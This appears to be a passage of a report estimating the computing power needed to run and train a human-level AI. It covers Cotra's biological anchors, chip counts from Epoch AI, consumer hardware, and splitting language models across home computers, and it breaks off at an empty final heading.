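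In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026). It could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. In November, OpenAI followed up with success rates from inside the company. Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

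A model with a 27-hour horizon should do much better than 46% on jobs of two to four hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the one from Google.

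I would not take those ratios too literally, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from general capability scores, and employees may sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could complete. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and it has a plausible explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models by trial and error on a huge scale.

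K3 is therefore a model that does some skilled work very well. A human-level AI might be larger than K3, or the same size but better trained, and we can't tell which from current evidence.

### From tokens to finished work

Even for tasks that models can do, the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a job. Today's leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often need more than one attempt:

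FLOP per finished job ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words per minute would produce the equivalent of about 30,000 tokens in that time. The model therefore used about 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the person, assuming thought can be measured in words.

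To keep up with that person, a model as wordy as GPT-5 would have to write 28 to 280 tokens per second, which requires 0.08 to 0.8 of an H100-equivalent on the rack described above. At 60 tokens per second, K3 would need about half an hour for the shorter version of the job and more than four and a half hours for the longer one, unless several instances divided the work. An estimate based on 20 tokens per second would be too low by a factor of up to 14.

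Agents also read much more than they write. caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* cites trials on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, in which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 per eight-hour run. Much of that input is usually the agent's own earlier work, which the software feeds back to the model at each step. Keeping the key-value cache between steps saves the model from processing it all again.

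SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists K3's prices as $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million of cached input and $15 per million of output. At those prices, the eight-hour run would cost about $95 with no caching and $16 if all the input were cached. Input would account for more than half of the cost even if it were all cached.

caseymilkweed used prices to estimate the hardware as well. About $80 of model use did the work of 13 human hours, or $6 per hour, which would rent an H100 for about half an hour. So one hour of expert work takes about half an H100-hour, on tasks that models can already do. Prices include profits and discounts, so this is a crude way to measure computing, but the result falls inside the range for K3.

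Teams of agents use even more computing power. Suppose 50 agents work on one project for ten days, each writing 60 tokens per second without a break. They would produce about 2.6 billion tokens. Running K3 at that rate would take about nine H100-equivalents, not counting any extra text the agents read, which is a lot for one job but very little for a data center.

Udinmwen reports that researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At K3's output price, that would buy 1.5 billion tokens a day, enough to occupy about 50 H100-equivalents around the clock. OpenAI's own models may well cost more per token, in which case the same money would buy fewer tokens.

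Failed attempts add to the total computation needed. If agents succeed 46% of the time and each attempt is independent, a finished job takes 2.2 attempts on average, and somebody has to recognize the successful one. Repetition doesn't help with tasks that the model fails every time.

A human-level AI may also need a larger model. Before K3, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. A model with ten times K3's active parameters, using as many tokens as GPT-5 does at its heaviest, would need about 8 H100-equivalents per copy. A reasonable range is therefore 0.1 to 10 H100-equivalents, and one is again a sensible central figure. The agreement with the brain-based estimate is encouraging but weak evidence, because either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten and nobody has yet measured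 a human-level AI.

If this estimate is wrong, the error should show up in how much computing models use per finished job as they learn to do work they now fail at. If they start passing tests like Hong's at K3's size and with GPT-5's token use, the lower half of the range is about right. If they pass only by using tens of millions of tokens for each hour of human work, even 10 H100-equivalents per copy could be too low, at least until better software reduces the computing needed.

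## Estimating the computing needed to train a human-level AI

A model that is cheap to run can be very expensive to make, because developers have to put it through trillions of tokens before it is any good. Each training token also costs about three times as much arithmetic as a token that the finished model writes. The chips first run the model forward, at two FLOP per active weight. They then work backward through it to find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more:

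training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. This took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for the finished model to generate 20 tokens per second for 1,400 years.

A model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing to train on the same text, and ten times as much to run. The ratio of training to running computing therefore depends on how much text or practice the model needs, not on its number of weights, and nobody knows how much a human-level AI would need.

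### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) took its reference points from biology because the best models of the time were so far from human-level that extrapolating from them alone seemed hopeless. Cotra worked with Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's report on the brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in her report would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This is close to human-level AI but not identical. All her estimates assume the training methods of 2020.

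The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It counts the computation in one person's brain from birth to peak productivity, which Cotra put at about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

If the brain figure is wrong by a factor of 100, which is quite possible, the answer could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26.

Cotra doubted that 10^24 would be enough. GPT-3 had already trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had practiced for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit a head start, such as a feel for faces and the structure of language. She therefore raised the median a thousandfold to 10^27, by her own account somewhat arbitrarily. She then raised it to 10^28, because if less were enough, some company would probably have done it already. Even then, she gave the lifetime anchor only a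 5% chance of being the right guide.

Most of her confidence went to three anchors based on neural networks. They start with a model somewhat less efficient than the brain, which needs 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-speed thinking and has about 3 × 10^14 weights. Cotra estimated how much data such a model needs from the way data requirements had grown in existing networks:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

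She called the length of a lesson the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience the model needs before it learns anything about how well it did. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately, while one that runs a company might wait years. With lessons of 32 seconds, her median works out to about 3 × 10^13 lessons:

10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^31 FLOP

Nine-hour lessons raise the median estimate to 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and year-long lessons raise it to 10^38. Cotra considered all of these plausible and called lesson length her biggest source of uncertainty.

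The genome anchor still assumes long lessons but far fewer parameters to learn. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so perhaps researchers only need to find a compact recipe for a brain that learns well. Cotra was skeptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about the same size. By the same logic, it would have cost only about $2 million to train a mouse-sized model that quickly picked up new video games, and nobody had made one.

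Finally, the evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous. Cotra thought engineers could search for intelligence much more efficiently than evolution, which used far larger populations than necessary and selected for intelligence very noisily. By this count, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do more than an early jellyfish. The calculation covers only brains, but simulated animals would also need a simulated environment, which Cotra took for granted.

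| Anchor | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short lessons | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium lessons | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long lessons | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | no estimate | 10% |

### Objections to the anchors

The median estimates span a factor of 10^13, and the probabilities used to weight them are personal judgments. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected that the model had many adjustable parts and gave a very wide range of answers, so nobody should draw strong conclusions about dates from it alone.

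The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more specific objection, about lesson length, in *AI Timelines*, a dialogue that included Cotra. He put the training requirement a few factors of ten lower than she did. He had lost enthusiasm for the comparison with the brain, and he expected that training a lot on short tasks and a little on long ones would work. Developers have since done roughly that, training models first to predict the next token and then on longer tasks. The time horizons that METR measures have risen from minutes to more than a day without anyone supplying trillions of day-long lessons.

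Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because he expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that no such method had appeared by early 2026 and that progress had mostly followed computing, as Cotra assumed.

Garfinkel (2019), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, identified a gap in arguments of this kind. The forecaster has to estimate how much computing the brain needs, predict when that much will be available, and also show that having it is nearly enough to train a capable system. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. The third step has since been tested for the lifetime anchor.

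### The largest training runs so far

The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. As of mid-2026, the largest training run it had estimated was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Larger runs have probably happened since, but the leading developers rarely publish the numbers. Outside guesses for the biggest models of 2026 are a little above 10^27 FLOP.

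These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated some models' training computation from their benchmark scores because the developers disclosed too little, so we can't use those estimates to test whether more computing produces better scores. The figures also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less computing than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments.

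With the methods of the past few years, neither a childhood's worth of brain computation (10^24 FLOP) nor 500 times as much has been enough to train a human-level AI. This is only weak evidence about what a better learning method could do with 10^24 FLOP. People learn from far less text than language models do, so a better method may well exist.

The runs also don't refute Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor just by falling short of 10^28 FLOP, because she was counting FLOP spent with 2020 software. If software became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 software. That exceeds the adjusted lifetime anchor but is only about one-eightieth of the anchor with short lessons. If software became ten times as efficient each year, the run exceeded both anchors. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and warns that different statistical assumptions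 can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

A larger training run doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' software improvements.

### Revised estimates

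Cotra's original forecast put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought a less capable AI would be enough. An AI that automated most AI research could speed up everything else, and she thought it could be smaller and train on shorter tasks than an AI that did all of science. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up research to her model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043.

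A larger correction came from the growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared both models with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing, meaning computing multiplied by software efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold per year. It grew 10.7-fold per year, which over five years is a factor of 140,000 instead of 600. Most of the error was in software efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year, while Cotra had expected about 30%. She had based her estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers and had said it was the part she researched least. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

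The correction changes how soon developers reach the anchors, but not the anchors themselves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the training requirements in Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE model both came from Cotra's method.

Other recent forecasts start from what models can do. The AI Futures team guessed that an AI needs a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up AI research. This guess allows a crude estimate of training computation. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold per year, about as fast as effective computing has grown. If the two keep rising together, extending the horizon from 27 hours to a working month of 170 hours would take about 6 times as much effective computing, and extending it to three months would take about 19 times as much. Starting from a training run of 10^27 FLOP, reaching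 these horizons would take around 10^28 FLOP with today's software.

This estimate is probably too low for a human-level AI, because the horizons mostly measure software work and the two growth rates come from different periods. Cotra's anchors give higher numbers, even if software efficiency has tripled each year for six years, which would reduce her short-lesson median to about 10^28 FLOP and her nine-hour median to about 4 × 10^31. A reasonable range with late-2026 software is therefore 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, and 10^29 is a fair central guess. If chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training, 10^29 FLOP would take 8 million H100-equivalents a year.

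The computing required may be falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes results that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The results are given in log-perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 per year after that. Because the trend is measured by date, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from larger training runs. Predicting code is also different from doing a job. The estimate of 10^29 FLOP is too high if models trained with 10^28 FLOP start doing the office work and research that current models fail at. It is probably too low if prediction keeps improving while those failures persist.

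### Why is a person so cheap to train?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out an odd difference between people and AI in how much computation training takes compared with a year of work. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky's figure of "several hundred million" for the same ratio.

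Karnofsky's figure is a forecast that follows from assumptions like Cotra's. At 10^16 FLOP/s, a year of work takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Several hundred million such years take about 10^32 FLOP, which lies between her anchors for short and medium lessons. So far, the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run one copy for a year has been lower. Grok 4's training took about 40,000 H100-years at 40% of peak speed, so the ratio is about 40,000 for a copy that needs one H100-equivalent. For the same copy, the central guess of 10^29 FLOP for training gives a ratio of 8 million. Both ratios are far higher than 20.

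Byrnes has no firm explanation beyond the fact that brains and language models learn differently. He mentions one from the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that people die long before they have learned as much as their brains could hold. The argument relies on a 2022 finding from DeepMind's Chinchilla model that training compute is best used with about 20 tokens per weight. By that ratio, a brain with 10^14 synapses would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, or six million years of experience at ten tokens per second.

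Byrnes thinks there is probably some truth in this, but he is somewhat skeptical that it explains most of the difference. He doubts that the brain's memory is large enough for the argument to work, and people often stop improving at a skill well within a lifetime. He also sees little reason to expect the cortex to follow a rule for language models.

Inheritance could explain more of the gap if evolution did the most computationally intensive part of the training. The genome is much too small to hold an educated adult's knowledge, but it could hold a very good way of learning. Part of the gap may also exist because a language model learns something about nearly every profession, rather than just one as an engineer does.

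The ratio affects who could train a human-level AI. If it is 20 and each copy needs one H100-equivalent, 20 such chips could train the AI in a year, and a university department could afford them. If Byrnes is right that a gaming PC can run such an AI, hobbyists could train one too. If the ratio is 8 million, only a few companies could try. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

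Byrnes suspects that the ratio makes little difference to regulation. He expects that somebody will eventually leak the weights, and that other people could then adapt the model for far less than it cost to train. That is a good argument about what happens after the first human-level AI exists, but the ratio still affects who builds it first and how many copies they can run right away. A company that spent a year training at a ratio of 8 million would already own enough chips to run 8 million copies. At a ratio of 20, the first developer might own enough for only 20, and any overhang would be in other people's computers.

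## Counting the computing hardware that exists

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so the best count comes from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the method for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI takes the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter and splits it among chip models, using what executives tell investors. It then divides each model's share by an estimated price to get the number of chips sold.

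In the year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from AI computing. If 80% of that came from the H100 and its close relative the H200, at about $28,000 each, then

$102.3 billion × 0.8 ÷ $28,000 ≈ 2.9 million chips

Epoch AI's more careful version, worked out quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

Price is the weakest input, because reported prices vary and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. Late in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's method had given 4.3 million and 2.5 million, about 8% above his first figure and 15% below his second.

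Epoch AI starts its estimate for Google's chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles their production. It is least sure about Amazon, where it relies on one company disclosure, some visible data centers and a few analysts. In most of its 90% ranges for individual figures, the top is roughly twice the bottom.

### The world total

By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million chips, which by coincidence also amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. That favors the higher figure, although chip makers sometimes record a sale before the final customer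 has the hardware.

Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That average includes 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold per year. Additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, by Epoch AI's later estimate, so the 3.3-fold rate is now too high to use in a forecast.

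The totals that Epoch AI published in May 2026 stop at the end of 2025, so a figure for late 2026 takes some extrapolation. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Growth of 2.5-fold per year is about 26% per quarter, so the four quarters of 2026 would add

5.7 + 7.2 + 9.0 + 11.3 ≈ 33 million H100-equivalents

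That makes 53 million sold by the end of 2026. About 42 million of them would be running by then if chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, or 33 million if they take two quarters. A fair round figure for early December is 40 million. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips give this some support. Epoch AI puts them at 2 million H100-equivalents in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025, so that part of the market has at least kept pace. Nvidia is a reason for caution, because it had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July.

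At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 40 million H100-equivalents can do 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak as 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which would nearly double the total. The lower total is the right comparison here because the earlier estimates of what one copy needs used the 10^15 figure.

Electricity use should show whether the count is several times too high. OpenAI said its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 16 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of all AI data centers at that time at "roughly tens of gigawatts." That is consistent with the count but too imprecise to detect a smaller error.

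### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Owners rent much of this to other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately:

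| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

The five add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the operating stock if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concluded that together they probably used less than half, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. Much of the rest went to smaller AI companies, models for images and biology, and the programs that choose posts and ads on social media.

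The leaders' share has probably risen since then. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports fourfold annual growth at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and a dollar also buys more computing each year. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute grew a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% within five years.

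Most of the hardware is in the United States. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China. The hardware is much less concentrated by site. Epoch AI projected that the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, which is under 3% of the world total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a count of more than 60 very large data centers, some still under construction, with a total of about 12 million H100-equivalents. So most of the world's AI chips are in smaller data centers, or in large ones missing from that count. A developer allowed to use every AI chip in the world would have to work across hundreds of sites.

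### Gaming cards, personal computers and phones

Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming cards, and the data on consumer hardware are much worse. Sales figures don't show how many old machines still work, and the advertised speed of a laptop or phone may refer to arithmetic that a language model can't use. The table below multiplies assumed unit counts and speeds, all round numbers, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

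| Hardware | Units in use | FLOP/s each | Memory each | Memory bandwidth | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 200 million | 2 × 10^13 | 8 GB | 300 GB/s | 4 million |
| Other personal computers | 1 billion | 10^12 | 16 GB | 50 GB/s | 1 million |
| Phones | 5 billion | 10^12 | 6 GB | 40 GB/s | 5 million |

The total is an estimated 10 million H100-equivalents, or 10^22 FLOP/s, with a plausible range of 3 million to 30 million. The central estimate is equal to a quarter of the AI chips now running in data centers.

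In 2022, homes and offices very likely had more raw computing power than all the AI data centers together, since the AI chips that Epoch AI counted for that year add up to only about 0.3 million H100-equivalents. The idea that people's home computers were a vast untapped reserve was therefore probably true at the time. That reserve still exists, but AI data centers now have more computing power.

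Consumer machines also have slow internet connections. Home users can typically upload about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The assumed gaming card reads its own memory about 40,000 times faster, and this gap strongly affects whether scattered machines can work together at all.

### The largest pools anyone has assembled

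Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, gives some idea of how much less computing power people lend than own. Its volunteers let their computers simulate how proteins move, for research that could lead to new drugs. The project peaked in 2020 at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which Epoch AI notes was more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that peak equals about 2,400 H100s. This somewhat understates the pool's capacity, because protein simulations use more precise and therefore slower arithmetic than language models do. If switching to 8-bit numbers made the pool four times faster, it would equal about 5,000 H100s running at their 8-bit speed. Colossus 2 is about 200 times larger.

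Folding@home's peak was one part in 4,000 of the consumer total estimated above. Home computers were slower in 2020, but even if their combined speed was a tenth of today's, volunteers contributed one part in 400 of that total, during a pandemic and for a cause that many people cared about.

Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency, attracts far more hardware by paying people around the world to run machines that guess at a mathematical puzzle. The network made about 943 × 10^18 guesses per second when Epoch AI looked at it in 2025. One Bitcoin mining company had put the cost of capacity for each 10^18 guesses per second at $30 million, including buildings and power equipment, which values the whole network at nearly $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same money would pay for an AI data center of about a gigawatt. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that data center would hold roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents,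 several hundred times Folding@home's peak.

The mining chips don't belong in the count, though, because they can only guess at the puzzle. Bitcoin does show how much hardware strangers will buy and run for pay without a central owner. Its power connections might also be useful if somebody replaced every mining machine with AI chips. At the 15 joules per 10^12 guesses that the mining company assumed for its own machines, the network draws about 14 gigawatts, enough for 13 million H100-equivalents. Those would cost over $400 billion at the price implied by Epoch AI's comparison.

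### From nominal to usable capacity

Running a language model typically achieves 5% to 30% of a chip's advertised peak speed, so 40 million H100-equivalents might do the work of 2 to 12 million running at full peak speed. Estimates based on the brain assume ideal hardware, so they need this discount. The estimate of 0.06 H100-equivalents for one conversation with Kimi K3 already allows for slow memory and low utilization, so applying the discount there would count it twice.

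The largest remaining reason to discount data-center chips is that they are busy. In December 2025 Epoch AI thought that a significant fraction of the world's AI compute could be idle for long periods. That now looks less likely, because Epoch AI has since reported that rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, which shouldn't happen if many owners have spare machines. A developer with OpenAI's share could run a new AI on 10% to 15% of the stock without anyone else's agreement. To use the rest, it would have to outbid other users, or governments would have to step in. Memory is a minor problem here, since data centers can join many chips with fast links. Lack of power mostly delays when owners can switch on chips they have already bought.

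Limited memory reduces the usable share of gaming cards more than any other factor. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 175 cards of 8 gigabytes each and leave no room for the conversation. Ordinary computers have the same problem, since it would take about 90 of them to hold the weights, and they are also slow. The memory limit disappears if somebody writes a human-level AI small enough for one machine, as Byrnes thinks likely, so the usable share of consumer hardware could be anything from almost none to most of it.

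Gaming cards are also less energy-efficient. Matching the peak speed of one H100 takes 50 of the cards in the table. At 200 watts each, they would draw 10 kilowatts, about nine times what a data center needs for the same speed. Running all 200 million cards at once would take 40 gigawatts, though the load would be spread across millions of household connections.

Power limits phones the most. A phone has no fan and must slow down when it gets hot. A 15 watt-hour battery would last three hours at 5 watts, so a phone could contribute for long only while charging. The world's phones are therefore the least useful part of the total, even though their 5 million H100-equivalents are the largest entry in the table.

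## Running one AI across scattered machines

At 1.4 terabytes, Kimi K3 is far too big for any ordinary home computer. To run it at home, people would have to divide it among many machines and pass the work between them over the internet. Whether that is practical depends mostly on how often the machines have to wait for each other.

### A brain made of home computers

People tried to build a distributed AI well before today's language models. From 2007 to about 2010, a Canadian start-up called Intelligence Realm ran Artificial Intelligence System, a volunteer project that aimed to simulate a human brain in real time. Volunteers downloaded a program that simulated neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. The company wanted to disprove a prediction by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that nobody could manage a real-time simulation before 2016. Izhikevich had simulated 100 billion neurons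 on 27 processors, but one second of activity took 50 days to simulate, about four million times slower than real time.

The project reached 100 billion simulated neurons, about as many as a human brain has, in July 2008. By April 2009 it had passed 700 billion, and in January 2010 it reported 7,119 participants. The system could still do only simple arithmetic, according to Information Age's *The distributed brain*, though the company thought it could in theory become conscious. The project's website disappeared after November 2010.

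The number of neurons simulated was a poor measure of progress, because a brain's abilities depend on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Nobody had a map of those connections for a human brain. Simulating 700 billion neurons without one is a bit like having the transistors for seven computers but no circuit diagram.

The volunteers also had far too little computing power. At about a million FLOP/s per Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, running 700 billion of them in real time would have required about 10^14 FLOP/s from each participant, thousands of times what a home computer could do in 2009. Messages between two homes can also take tens of milliseconds, while neurons often signal each other within a few milliseconds.

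Volunteer computing works much better when the pieces of a job are independent. SETI@home, for example, sent each computer a stretch of radio recordings to search for signs of alien life, and the computer could work on it for hours without data from any other participant. Folding@home's protein simulations also suited this arrangement. A language model is harder to distribute because each token depends on the one before it.

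### Ways to split a model

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the simplest way to split it is to give each machine a few consecutive layers. Each machine runs its layers and sends the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the next machine. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes 24 kilobytes per token for a model of GPT-3's size. The weights never move, so even a slow connection can carry the traffic.

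Another way is to split every layer among all the machines. Data centers often do this because it makes a single conversation faster, but the machines must exchange results at every layer. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers, so if each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, each token takes at least 3 seconds.

Operators can also split models like K2.6 by experts. Each machine stores some of the experts, and each token's numbers travel to the machines that hold its chosen experts and back. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that this moves no more data than splitting within layers, as long as there are far fewer machines than active experts. But the round trips at nearly every layer would still take about 6 seconds per token. *Multi-Turn Distributed Inference with Mixture of Experts for 6G Edge--Cloud Networks* (2026) tests this kind of split with emulated delays of only 2 to 20 milliseconds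 between sites.

Splitting by layers usually works best over the internet because the number of delays depends on the number of machines rather than the number of layers.

### The delay for one conversation

K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes. That would fit on 21 gaming cards of 24 gigabytes each, but the cards also need memory for the conversation, so 25 is more realistic. The token's numbers pass through all 25 cards, and the last card sends the finished token back to the first. At 50 milliseconds per hop,

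25 hops × 50 milliseconds = 1.25 seconds per token

Sending 24 kilobytes over a typical home connection adds about 3 milliseconds per hop. If K2.6 uses 4% of its weights for each token, as K3 does, reading them takes 20 milliseconds in total. One token therefore takes about 1.35 seconds, or 0.74 tokens per second. Faster cards would barely help because each one is idle nearly all the time.

The figure of 50 milliseconds is a reasonable assumption. *Agora* (2026), which is about training models on volunteers' machines, gives round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a hop is half a round trip. With hops of 10 milliseconds, the same 25 cards would generate about 3 tokens per second.

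The number of cards could easily be higher, because whole layers don't divide evenly among cards. K2.6 might need 30 or so. The problem is worse for K3, because each of its 93 layers takes about 15 gigabytes. A 24-gigabyte card can hold only one, so the model would need 93 cards and take about 5 seconds per token. A typical gaming card, with 8 gigabytes, couldn't hold even one layer.

Software can reduce the waiting by guessing. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, work out what this saves when a model runs on several machines:

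network delay per token ≈ delay for one full pass ÷ tokens accepted per pass

If the large model accepts four tokens per pass, the 25 cards would generate nearly 3 tokens per second. Song and colleagues measured about four accepted tokens per pass in some tests, and speedups of up to 2.6 times. However, they used small models and fast data-center links, so results over home connections could be quite different.

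### Why the total can still be high

While one conversation's numbers are traveling, the cards can work on other conversations. The total output is therefore much higher than the speed of any single one:

total tokens per second ≈ number of conversations ÷ seconds per full pass

This holds until some part of the system reaches its limit. A home connection that uploads 7.5 megabytes per second can send the numbers for about 300 tokens per second. Memory may run out sooner. The 25 cards have 600 gigabytes in total, which leaves 100 gigabytes for the conversations' key-value caches. That can hold about 350 conversations of 8,000 tokens, which together would produce about 260 tokens per second.

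AI agents often work with much longer texts. At 100,000 tokens each, only 28 conversations fit, and the total drops to 21 tokens per second. The cards have the arithmetic speed of about two H100s, so this is roughly 10 tokens per second per H100-equivalent. The data-center rack in the earlier K3 example produced about 330 tokens per second per H100-equivalent with texts of the same length. The two models differ, but not nearly enough to explain a 30-fold gap.

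Each card added to a chain makes room for about seven more of these long conversations but also adds 53 milliseconds to every pass, so a single chain could never exceed about 130 tokens per second (7 ÷ 0.053), however long it was. *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), from Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for pooling GPUs, makes the same general point about chains whose output is limited by memory. People with spare cards would do better to start a second chain.

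Guessing also works less well when many conversations share the connections, because the machines must send numbers for every guessed token, including the wrong ones. In one test in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026), guessing reduced total output from 95 to 75 tokens per second over 250-megabit links. The paper's system, BloomBee, turns guessing off when the connection is too slow.

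### What people have measured

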